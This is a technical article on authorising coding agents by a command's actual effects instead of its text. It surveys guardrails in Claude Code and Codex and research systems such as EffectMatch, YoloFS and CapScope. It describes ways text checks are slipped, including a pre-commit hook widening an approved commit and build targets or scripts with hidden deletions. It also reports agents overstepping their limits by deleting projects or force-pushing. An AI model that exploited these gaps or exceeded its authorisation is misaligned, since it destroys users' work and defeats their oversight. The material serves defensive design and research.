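# Exact-effect authorisation for coding agents: approving what a patch or shell command does, not its text

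## Coding agents, permission checks and the effects of a command

Exact-effect authorisation is a way to control coding agents, the AI systems that edit files and run programs on a developer's computer. Most permission checks for these agents are based on whether the text of a proposed action looks safe. Exact-effect authorisation instead checks which files the action would change or delete, which secrets it would read, which programs it would start and which machines it would contact. The action takes effect only if these consequences are within what the user has permitted.

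### The agent loop

A large language model produces only text, so to act on a computer it needs tools and a program that runs them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, call that program the harness and describe its work as a loop. The user starts the agent in a project directory, its workspace, and types a task. The harness passes the task to the model with a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that gives a tool's name and its arguments. The harness checks the call, sometimes by asking the user. If the call passes, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next call. A session can repeat this loop hundreds of times. Because the model can reach files only through the harness, the pause between a tool call and its execution is the obvious place for a gate,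 which is a check that allows, blocks or refers an action before it takes effect.

Some tools are built into the harness and do one fixed job, such as reading a file or applying a patch, which is a list of lines to remove from and add to named files. The shell tool is open-ended. A shell is the program behind a terminal window. It takes a line of text, such as `git status`, and starts the programs that the line names. Each running program is a process, and a process can start others. Processes can reach the disk or the network only through system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file, delete one or connect to an address. A short command can trigger many system calls. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, recorded those behind `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a 29-character command line, and the log was 165 KB.

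### Three guardrails

Zhong and colleagues divide the guardrails in current harnesses into three groups: path policies on the built-in tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes. The groups differ in the information available to them.

A path policy works from exact information when the model uses a built-in tool. The harness implements these tools, so a call to edit `src/app.py` gives it both the operation and the file, and it can apply a rule for that path. Programs started from the shell open files without going through the harness, so a rule enforced this way does not cover them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also applies its path rules to some shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens a file itself.

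A filter compares the command string with a set of patterns, then allows the command, refuses it or asks the user. Zhong and colleagues counted the default patterns in six harnesses and found none in Cursor, ten in OpenCode and about 150 in Claude Code, the highest count. All of these patterns apply to the string. Anthropic warns its users that such a rule covers the form in which the agent usually writes a command and is not a security boundary around the program. Zhong and colleagues identify filters that don't check effects as a cause in 52 of the 290 public reports of file misuse they collected. Some harnesses now use a language model instead of a filter. Unlike a pattern, the model can weigh the command against the user's request, but it still reads only text.

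A sandbox limits a command's effects directly, at the point where processes ask the operating system for files and connections. It confines the command, and every process the command starts, to certain paths and network addresses, regardless of how the command is written. But someone has to set these limits before the command is known, usually once for a whole session, so the limits must be wide enough for everything the agent may legitimately need.

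### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

For permission checks, Claude Code relies mainly on a model that reads text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this default for four subscription plans in August, and recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic documents a fixed order of checks for this mode, starting with the user's own rules. Reads and edits inside the working directory then mostly pass without review, except for edits to protected paths. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a second model that blocks actions that exceed the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to follow hostile text the agent has read. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than read-only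 lookups. Claude Code removes the results of those calls so that hostile text in a file cannot influence the classifier directly.

By default, the classifier blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, among other actions. This rule concerns an effect, but the classifier has to infer from a command's wording whether that effect will occur. The harness supplies information about the workspace for one class of commands, those that would discard changes not yet saved in Git, the version-control program. Before such a command, Claude Code runs `git status` to check for unsaved changes and passes the result to the classifier. Unattended runs start in Manual mode, where the harness denies every call that needs approval unless the user has set up a rule or a program to grant it.

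Claude Code also has a sandbox, which is off by default. Anthropic says it covers shell commands and their child processes but not the built-in file tools. Sandboxed commands can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added, and they need approval to connect to a new network domain. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside it, unless the user has turned that option off.

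Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two main controls, which OpenAI describes in *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox mode sets what commands can technically do, and the approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask. By default, commands can write inside the workspace but have no network access, and Codex asks before going beyond these limits. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, `.git` and Codex's own settings directory stay read-only even inside the workspace. Commands can read most of the machine because compilers and build tools need files from many places, but OpenAI acknowledges that this may expose configuration files containing keys. Requests to leave the sandbox go to the user or, if the user chooses, to a second agent, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Actions that stay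 inside the sandbox are not reviewed.

By default, Claude Code has a model judge most consequential shell commands by their text. Codex's default uses the operating system to limit a command's effects, but nobody judges what the command does within those limits. Apart from the one check of Git's status, neither default includes a check of what a given command would do in the current workspace.

### Effects as a function of command and state

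An effect is a consequence that an action has outside the running program. Let E(c, s) be the set of effects that a command c has when it runs on a machine in state s. A check on the command's text uses only c and does not take s into account.

The idea has a formal footing in the study of build tools, the programs that turn source code into finished software. Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt (2022), in *Forward Build Systems, Formally*, model a command as a function that takes a whole file system and returns two lists, the files read and the files written. Their example is `gcc -c file.c`, which compiles one source file. Which further files the compiler opens depends on what `file.c` contains, so no fixed list attached to the command's text could be right. They add a condition. Take two states s₁ and s₂. If every file that c reads in s₁ has the same contents in s₂, then

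E(c, s₁) = E(c, s₂).

This is useful for approving effects in advance, because a finding about a command stays valid as long as the files it read stay the same, whatever else changes on the disk. Spall and colleagues state that they assume commands are deterministic and the record of what they read and wrote is complete. Their model also leaves out directories and every file operation other than reading and writing, so it cannot represent deletions. For coding agents, the state s must also include environment variables, installed programs, the clock and the replies of remote servers, and E must include more than files. For example, an installer that fetches the newest version of a package can have different effects on different days even if nothing on the local disk has changed.

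Wu and colleagues give an example in which the dependence on s is easy to see. `make` is a build program. It reads a file named Makefile, in which the project's developers have listed named targets and, under each, the shell commands to run. By convention the target `clean` removes whatever earlier builds produced. A user asks an agent to remove the build artifacts and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`, which is what most developers would type. In workspace A the `clean` target deletes `src/` and `.git/`, the source code and the project's recorded history. In workspace B it deletes only `build/`, which the next `make` regenerates. Leaving aside the processes and the harmless reads:

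E(`make clean`, s_A) = {delete `src/`, delete `.git/`}

E(`make clean`, s_B) = {delete `build/`}

Path policies on the built-in tools do not apply, since `make` runs from the shell. A filter receives the same string both times and must return the same answer, so it either allows the loss in A or falsely blocks a harmless clean-up in B. Claude Code's classifier has little more to go on if the agent has only read the Makefile, because the contents came back as a tool result. Codex's default sandbox would prevent only part of the loss in A. It keeps `.git` read-only, so the history survives, but deleting `src/` is an ordinary write inside the workspace, so it succeeds and destroys any uncommitted work there.

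### Kinds of effect

The deletions in workspace A are local file changes, as are file creations, overwrites and renames. Restoring a copy made beforehand can reverse all of them.

Reading protected data can expose it without changing anything on disk. When a command prints an `.env` file, where projects commonly keep passwords and keys, the output goes back to the model as a tool result. If the model runs on a provider's servers, that output leaves the machine. Wu and colleagues therefore record successful reads of credential files even when no output or network traffic follows. Ordinary reads are far too numerous to record this way, so somebody has to decide which data count as protected.

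The processes a command starts matter because a command like `make` does most of its work through the shells, compilers and linkers it launches. E(c, s) has to cover `make` and all its descendant processes. A process that keeps running after the command finishes, such as a development server, is itself a lasting effect.

External effects happen on another machine or service. Examples are pushing to a shared repository, publishing a package and deleting a record in a remote database. Restoring local files does not undo them. A request that only fetches data also counts, because the request itself can send information out.

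Deferred effects, which occur when another program runs later, are the hardest to recognise. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that alters a code formatter installed inside the project. The sandbox permits the change, which has no effect until the user next saves a file and the editor runs the formatter outside the sandbox. When the agent makes it, this is an ordinary local file change, so the kinds of effect overlap, and the approver has to consider what will run a changed file and when. Wu and colleagues single out effects that occur during later installs, builds, commits and start-ups. A patch to source code has deferred effects almost by definition, because source code is meant to be run.

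### Permitted effects, exact or bounded

Let P be the set of effects that the user's task permits. The aim of effect-based authorisation is that a command takes hold only if

E(c, s) ⊆ P,

that is, only if every effect it has is a permitted one. For the request to clean and recompile, P would contain deletions and new files under `build/` and the starting of compilers. Workspace B passes and workspace A does not. Had the user asked to wipe the project and begin afresh, P would be larger and the deletions in A would be in order. Wu and colleagues make the same point: what one task requests, another makes harmful. No list of dangerous effects, however good, can stand in for knowledge of the task.

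P can be a bound or an exact list. A bound describes a region, such as "anything under `build/`, no network". The permission profiles in OpenAI's *Permissions* are bounds that assign read, write or deny to paths and allow or deny to network domains. A profile can make the workspace writable, deny access to every `.env` file in it and allow network access to a single host. Bounds are convenient because nobody needs to know the command beforehand. But a bound admits every combination of effects inside it, including ones nobody thought of, and it may not distinguish between kinds of effect. In a Codex profile, "write" covers creating, renaming and deleting, so a profile cannot let an agent edit the files in `src/` while forbidding it to delete them.

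An exact list names each effect and its target: delete `build/main.o`, delete `build/app`, write these contents to that file. Producing the list requires knowing what the command would do, either by analysing it or by first running it on a staged copy. The list is also brittle, since one temporary file with a random name is enough to make two runs differ. However, it catches some failures that the subset test misses. Suppose a command should copy a directory and then delete the original, and the user has permitted both effects. If the copy fails but the deletion succeeds, the data are lost even though every effect that occurred was in P. An approver who accepts the copy and the deletion as one set has not accepted the deletion alone. In strict exact-effect authorisation, the approver, which may be a person, a set of rules or a model, accepts one concrete set of effects, and the harness applies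 exactly that set.

A sandbox is a limit, enforced by the operating system, on what a command is able to do. It does not determine whether the user wants a particular effect. Deleting `src/` in workspace A is within Codex's default limits, but it is the opposite of what the user asked for. OpenAI accepts that harmful actions remain possible inside the sandbox, and relies on the model's training and alignment to keep its use of the access in line with the user's intent. Authorisation instead requires a decision about the particular effects. The sandbox is still needed, because a harness that runs a command to learn its effects has to keep the command from reaching anything outside the staged copy while it runs.

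## Why checking the command's text is not enough

Inferring a command's effects from its wording is unreliable because many commands can have the same effect, and one command can have many different effects.

### Many commands with one effect

A command can delete a file by running `rm`, `git clean`, a build target or a Python script. A developer who wants to forbid deletion with text patterns needs one for each of these, and for every other program that can delete a file.

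Rules that allow commands have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* calls patterns that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". One example is a rule meant to let `curl`, a program that fetches web addresses, contact only GitHub. The rule stops matching if the agent types an extra space, puts an option before the address or writes `https` where the rule has `http`, even though the command still does what the user meant to permit.

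Harness developers can remove some of this variation before matching. Claude Code splits a compound command at operators such as `&&` and requires a rule to match each part. It also ignores a few wrappers, such as `timeout`, that only change how a program runs. A stricter harness can refuse everything its rules do not recognise. This blocks the unlisted ways of deleting a file, but it also blocks more harmless commands and still depends on the recognised commands having known effects.

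### One command with many effects

Some of the variation comes from arguments. A rule that matches only the start of a command covers every way of finishing it. Anthropic warns that a general rule for an environment runner covers any command given to it, because these tools set up a development environment and then run whatever command follows their name.

Carefully checking a command's arguments can deal with much of this, but not with commands such as `make clean` that take their instructions from a file. For instance, `npm run test` runs whatever the project's `package.json` file lists under "test". In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code permission to run commands beginning with `npm run test` in a project whose test script also read a file that the permission did not mention. In all 20 runs, the agent ran the tests and the script read the file.

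A command's effect also depends on its environment. In `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, the shell replaces `$DIR` with a value set elsewhere. If that value is empty, the command deletes from the root of the file system. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code treats every command of this form as a possible deletion from the root, whatever the variable contains. In auto mode, the classifier also blocks a recursive forced deletion if its target is a variable not assigned in the part of the conversation the classifier receives. The block clears when the user names the exact path, or when the agent reissues the command with the path written out. Writing out the path copies the missing fact from the state s into the command c. That works for a single path, but nobody could write all of a project's build scripts into each command.

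### An approved Git commit with an unapproved change

Wang's main example of a harmless-looking command with an extra effect involves Git's configuration. A Git commit records changes in the project's history. Normally it includes only the changes that someone has added to the index, Git's list of what the next commit will contain. A pre-commit hook is a script that Git runs automatically just before each commit.

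Wang set up a Git repository with two tracked files, a source file and a file of scratch notes. The notes had a recent edit that was not in the index. A pre-commit hook ran `git add -A`, which adds every change in the project to the index. Claude Code had permission to run exactly `git commit -m "wip"`, and it received an ordinary programming task with no hostile text anywhere.

In 9 of 20 runs (45%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 66%), the Git commit included the edit to the notes, which the agent had not asked for. In eight of those runs the agent issued the approved text unchanged, and in the ninth it only added a harmless `git status` afterwards. In ten other runs it tried a narrower Git commit, such as one that named only the source file, and Claude Code refused because the text no longer matched the approved command. These apparently safer commands were the only ones refused. In the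 last run the agent attempted no Git commit. Every Git commit that went through therefore included the notes, and the 45% reflects how often the agent happened to type the approved text.

The experiment shows that an executed command can match the approved one character for character and still have an effect that the approver could not have read from it. The numbers do not estimate how often this happens in practice, because Wang planted the hook and tested one harness with one model. The runs were also not fully independent, since each inherited plugins and a summary of an earlier session from the same machine. Wang also chose the policy that determines what counts as unapproved, under which an approval covers what its text names or directly produces. A developer who had written the hook might have expected the notes to be included.

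### Why a cryptographic token did not help

Wang also tried to bind each approval more tightly to the action it covers. The defence, called Approval Token, computes a code from seven fields:

token = HMAC_k(user, agent, session, tool, hash of arguments, scope, expiry time)

HMAC is a keyed hash, so only a program with the secret key k can compute the code, and changing any field changes the code. The scope is the approved command or pattern, and for a standing rule it also replaces the arguments. Before each tool call runs, a checking program recomputes the code from the actual call's fields and refuses the call if no valid token matches.

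Wang replayed the recorded runs through this check. It worked well where a field had changed. In 18 of 19 runs, a helper agent had used an approval given to the main agent, and the check stopped all 18. It also stopped all 20 runs in which an approval carried over from another session, although Wang had made up the earlier session's identifier rather than recording two real sessions. In the Git experiment, the check reduced the number of runs that included the notes only from nine to eight. It stopped the run with `git status` added because the token required an exact match. In a separate live test, the check refused five of the agent's six shell commands and allowed the approved Git commit, which again picked up the notes.

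The user, agent, session, tool and text were the same at approval and at execution. Only the effects, E(c, s), went beyond what the approver had accepted. The seven fields do not include effects, so a stronger key or a longer hash would make no difference. Adding a fingerprint of the workspace and comparing it before execution would not have helped either, because the hook was already there at approval and the comparison would have found no change. Wang concludes that someone has to work out, at the time of approval, what the command would do with the hooks and scripts already present. Wang did not build such a check and leaves it as an open problem.

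### Public reports of file misuse

To study ordinary use, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The reports cover 13 harnesses and date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand to define the categories, then had an agent label all 290. They compared the agent's labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed the other 190 manually.

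A report could have more than one cause. The researchers found harness failures in 218 reports, model mistakes in 168 and problems with the user's review in 105. Besides the 52 cases of filters that did not check effects, the harness failures included 77 in which the path rules for built-in tools did not cover a shell command, and 41 in which a sandbox was too strict for legitimate work or too loose to prevent the harm.

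In 31 reports, the user had approved a prompt that did not give enough information. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt for replacing the word "hello" in one file. The user saw a shell script that tested whether the file existed, changed that one word and then searched for the result. The user could also approve the script and never be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the agent can reach. Short commands can be just as uninformative. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

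Among the reports where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered, 40% described permanent harm (23% total data loss and 17% partial loss, such as work not yet committed to Git). Another 29% described harm that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% described harm that was easy to reverse.

These percentages are not failure rates, because people wrote the reports after something had gone wrong and nobody counted the sessions in which nothing did. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor do not show which is safer, because the numbers also depend on how many people use each product and where they complain. Permanent losses may be over-represented, since a user who restores a file in a minute has less reason to report it, and leaks that nobody noticed are mostly missing. The study does show that these failures recur across many products. Direct tests support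 the point about filters. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight production coding agents in November 2026 and found that each one's checker allowed some commands whose effects broke the configured policy.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve every command does not solve the problem, even when the danger is plain from the text, because people who see many approval requests tend to stop examining them (approval fatigue). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97% and reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless.

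Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Developers might be more careful with their own files than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The experiment also favours text checks, because the planted commands were recognisably dangerous as written. A dangerous command that looked like `make clean` would have been harder for both the testers and the classifier to catch.

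Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes repeated approval partly to fatigue and the pressure to keep work moving, and cautions against treating it as growing trust. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) indicate that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so experience does not simply make people careless.

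Many users respond to the prompts by removing them. In 80 of the 290 public reports, the user had let actions run without review. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python.

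### Claude Code's classifier

Anthropic built auto mode for people who would otherwise approve everything. Its classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict on each action it receives, with instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs if the first stage allows it; otherwise, the second stage reads the same input, reasons about it and makes the final decision. The classifier does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action.

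The instructions tell the classifier to judge an action by its real-world impact, not its surface wording. If the agent writes a script during the session and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script's contents because they appear in an earlier tool call. It can't see the contents of a script that was already in the project before the session.

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions: ordinary use by its employees, real "overeager" actions in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and synthetic attempts to send private data out.

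| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has blocked, so it removes most of the false blocks but also releases some actions that should have stayed blocked. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic measured this rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier and has since changed the default to Sonnet 5.

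In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. In the notation of the previous section, it estimated E(c, s) roughly correctly but misjudged P, the set of permitted effects. Better information about effects would not fix that error by itself. However, the sample may understate how often the classifier misjudges effects, because it contains actions that an employee refused or a later review flagged, and people are less likely to notice harm hidden inside a script.

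In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on harder cases, in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that should have been blocked, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload, and do not regard the two as contradictory. They also found that when the expected command-line program was missing, agents often made the same change by editing a file, so whether an effect is checked can depend on how the agent produces it.

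Anthropic has since improved auto mode partly by giving the classifier facts about the state. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks in 2026, Anthropic responded mainly by adding context, including the state of the Git repository and whether it was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate for normal use.

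### What text checks are good for

Text checks are fast. Li measured a median delay of 1.28 milliseconds per task for ShellPlan, a gate that decides without running the command. A classifier takes longer because it calls a model, but like a filter, it doesn't run the command. Avoiding execution matters most for commands with external effects. A harness can refuse a force-push or a production deployment based on its wording, whereas a trial run against the real server would already have changed it.

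Text checks also stop accidents that are visible in the command. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell reads an unquoted `~` as the name of that directory. Claude Code now asks the user about `rm` commands aimed at the home directory, the root of the file system or the working directory, even in the mode that skips nearly all other prompts. Anthropic describes this check as a guard against model error. Lecture slides from UT Austin likewise describe patterns that deny command strings as "guardrails against accidents", not as security against a determined process.

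Some simple commands have effects that can be predicted almost entirely from their text. `pwd` prints the name of the current directory in any ordinary workspace, and Claude Code runs it without asking. A harness can therefore use a quick text check to allow the few commands whose effects are fixed by their wording and refuse those that are plainly destructive. Build targets, project scripts, package installers and Git commands that trigger hooks need a further check.

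## Writing down which effects are allowed

To check what a build target or an installer does, a harness must compare the action's effects with the permitted ones. An effect manifest lists P, the set of permitted effects for an action, in a form that a program can read.

### The parts of a manifest

Each line of a manifest needs a kind of effect and a target. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small permission language of this form, in which `fs.write` takes a path, `proc.execute` takes a program, and `net.connect` takes a network address. A path can stand for one file or a whole directory tree. This is enough to state what an action may touch, but permission to write to a settings file covers both changing one line and emptying the file. An exact manifest therefore also gives the permitted values or counts, such as the final text of a file or the number of files the action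 may remove.

The author also has to state what must stay unchanged. Otherwise, a manifest that permits deleting `build/app` doesn't settle whether the same command may delete `src/`. Finally, a permission has to end. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a program that compares what an agent's action did with what somebody approved. Each approval works once, has an expiry time and lapses if the state it depends on changes. For example, if a company approves a payment and then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer counts. Similarly, an edit to the Makefile should cancel an earlier approval of `make clean`.

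A manifest for `make clean` might look like this, if `build/` contains two files:

```
may delete       build/main.o, build/app and the empty build/
may start        make, sh, rm
network          none
must not change  everything else, including src/ and .git/
valid for        one run, while the Makefile stays the same
```

The author can write this manifest from the user's request and a directory listing, without reading the Makefile. In workspace B from the earlier example, the command stays within the manifest, but in workspace A it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which the manifest doesn't allow, so the harness can reject the result.

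The exact list works here because the project is tiny. A large project may have thousands of object files, and the list changes as developers add source files. "Anything under `build/`" is then the practical choice, and it usually does little harm because the next build recreates the files. It does more harm if a developer has left handwritten notes in `build/`, because the bound permits their deletion too.

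Installing a package is harder to describe in advance. When an agent runs `npm install express`, npm, the usual package installer for JavaScript, adds a line to `package.json` and downloads the package into `node_modules/`. It also downloads the packages that `express` depends on, and the packages those depend on. Unless the project has already fixed the versions, npm chooses them during the installation. Nobody can list the resulting files beforehand, and few people would read the list. A workable manifest mixes exact lines with bounds:

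```
may change       package.json: add one dependency, express
may change       package-lock.json: any contents
may write        anything under node_modules/ and npm's cache
may start        npm, node; no install scripts
network          the npm registry only
must not read    .env, SSH keys
must not change  everything else
valid for        one run, within ten minutes
```

If the project has a lock file, which records the version and a hash of every package, the author can tighten the manifest by requiring each download to match its recorded hash. This determines the contents of thousands of files without naming them. The ban on install scripts will wrongly block some packages that use them to compile parts of their code.

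The "everything else" line matters most during an installation, where many changes look routine. Zhong and colleagues built a test project whose installation set-up step also overwrote `config.json` and `.env` with production defaults. A reviewer could mistake those changes for normal set-up, but they would violate this manifest.

### EffectMatch and its three outcomes

EffectMatch makes the comparison precise. Before execution, the approving party fixes the approved outcome A. This is a multiset of changes, meaning that order does not matter but repetition does, so one email and two identical emails are different outcomes. In the main example of Zhang and colleagues, a company approves marking invoice 4711 as paid:

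A = {invoice 4711, status: pending → paid}

The agent proposes the correct database command. However, the database contains a trigger, a rule that runs further statements automatically, and this one inserts a notification. The observed outcome is

E = A ⊎ {insert a notification for invoice 4711},

where ⊎ combines two multisets and keeps repeats. Checking the command would not reveal the notification. Reading the invoice back afterwards would not either, because the invoice really is marked as paid.

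EffectMatch puts each result into one of three classes:

- **Exact:** the record of effects is complete, and E = A.
- **Diverged:** the record is complete, and E ≠ A.
- **Indeterminate:** EffectMatch cannot establish that the record is complete.

The invoice update has diverged. EffectMatch has kept both writes in an open database transaction, so it can discard them together.

Equality is stricter than the earlier test E ⊆ P because a missing effect also counts as a divergence. It therefore catches the earlier case of a failed copy followed by a successful deletion. The indeterminate class is needed because an empty log can mean either that nothing happened or that nothing was being recorded. Before running an action on the PostgreSQL database, EffectMatch checks that it can record or block every route to a lasting change, and it does not start if it finds a route it cannot classify.

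The result also depends on how much detail is recorded about each effect, which EffectMatch fixes in advance in what Zhang and colleagues call a profile. A coarse profile counts the writes to each table, so it would accept the right number of writes with the wrong values. A finer one records each row and its new value. Profiles also differ in whether they record every write or only the net change from start to end.

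Zhang and colleagues wrote the approved outcomes for a set of tasks by hand, using the request, the starting data and the business rules, and then introduced faults into the tasks. In three database tasks, they added a hidden write, removed a row or altered a value without changing the submitted command. EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs. AgentSpec, which applied a rule to the command, allowed all 27, although it caught all nine unapproved writes in a separate test where they were visible in the command.

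In twelve shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong results and committed all 36 clean runs. It also committed 27 runs in which a repeated call had made no difference to the final state. A simpler workflow, which discarded the changes whenever a tool reported an error, accepted all 117 wrong results and blocked 12 correct ones. On a larger set of 206 tasks, EffectMatch again committed no wrong results, but for those tasks the researchers took the approved outcome from an earlier clean run. These results are good evidence for the comparison, but they don't show that users could write such precise outcomes in daily work.

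In another test, Zhang and colleagues prepared 38 pairs of actions, each with a clean version and a version with a hidden effect. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, only the information available before execution. The model let both versions through in 8 pairs and withheld both in 30, so it admitted 8 hidden effects and stopped 30 clean actions. A more capable model could not have told the versions apart either, because the information was identical within each pair. Comparing the effects after execution separated all 38 pairs.

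### From databases to files

The three classes do not depend on databases. Zhang and colleagues list atomic file replacement, which swaps an old file for a finished new one in a single step, among the operations EffectMatch can hold for inspection. One of their tests used an invoice stored in a file. But they did not evaluate shell commands in a software project, where three differences matter.

A database can keep a transaction open and use triggers to record each write. An ordinary project directory has no transactions or triggers, so the harness has to stage the changes and record them itself. A shell command can also write outside the workspace, leave a process running or use the network, whereas Zhang and colleagues restricted the privileges of EffectMatch's database account. It is therefore harder to get a complete record of a shell command's effects, and more results would be indeterminate.

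File contents also vary for harmless reasons. Some compilers put the current time into their output, so two good builds of the same source can differ. For build products, a manifest should usually fix the file names and leave the contents open. It should also cover only net changes, because a build may create and remove temporary files, and nobody wants to approve each one.

A program can check a long manifest quickly. EffectMatch compared 500 effects in a median of 2.92 milliseconds. Most of the effort goes into writing a correct manifest.

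### Path rules and questions at the moment of access

YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, avoids most of that writing. The user assigns policies to paths, and YoloFS applies them to every program the agent starts. There are five policies:

| Policy | Reading and running files | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| allow | permitted | permitted |
| write-ask | permitted | asks the user |
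| read-only | permitted | refused |
| ask | asks the user | asks the user |
| deny | refused | refused |

A path without its own rule inherits the policy of the nearest parent directory that has one. If the user makes `src/` read-only and sets `src/generated/` to allow, `src/parser/lex.c` is read-only and `src/generated/table.c` is writable. For the clean-up task, the user could set `build/` to allow and make `src/` and `.git/` read-only. These three rules would prevent the loss in workspace A, whichever program tried to cause it, but they would not protect the notes in `build/`.

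The two asking policies postpone the decision until a program needs the file. YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the name of the process. The user can answer for this one access or set a rule for later ones. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the access. The agent cannot answer the questions or change the rules.

Zhong and colleagues chose this design because people find it hard to predict which files a task will need. Rigid policies were a cause in 130 of the 290 public reports they studied. In one, a user switched off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

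In a test with 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed 99% and 98% of the tasks respectively. Codex also averaged 0.4. Each task was a single file operation, and the test program selected "don't ask again" whenever it could. An installation that touches many directories could produce far more questions and bring back approval fatigue. The user also sees only that a process is trying to write to a settings file, not what it will write. This matters less in YoloFS because it stages all writes for later review. Questions are most useful before a process reads secrets, because later review can't undo the read.

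### Who writes the manifest

Suppose an agent misreads a request to clean up and decides that `src/` is left over from an old version. If the agent also writes the manifest, it will list the deletion of `src/`, and the command's effects will match the manifest exactly. If the agent supplies the record of effects as well, even a false record will match. Zhang and colleagues call this self-attestation. In EffectMatch, the task owner or the application supplies the approved outcome, a registered observer records the effects, and a separate program compares them. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the approval with one that matched the effects but came from an untrusted source. EffectMatch rejected all 20 of these approvals, but accepted all 20 when the researchers removed its check on the source.

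*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to one request to an outside service. A model can draft the manifest, but the manifest takes effect only after the user has reviewed every field that grants authority and signed the result.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system that spares the user most of the work of writing permissions. A separate model call drafts them from the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code then validates the draft and freezes it before the agent reads any file contents, so hostile text in the project cannot widen the permissions later. If the agent needs more permissions, only the user can grant them.

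In five Python repair tasks with planted instructions, the effect those instructions called for occurred in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 under three looser policies. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the other policies. CapScope also gives each helper agent its own smaller set of permissions, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of drafting permissions early. Its permissions for shell commands still apply to the text of the command, so Bouras and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox.

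Models cannot yet write such drafts reliably. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) introduced AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks with human-reviewed answers, for which a model has to state the files it needs to read, write or execute. Leading models often left out permissions that the task required and, in the same answer, granted sensitive ones that it did not. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error, either too broad or too tight. Results improved when the model first went through the task step by step and listed everything it might need, then examined each entry and removed what it could not justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

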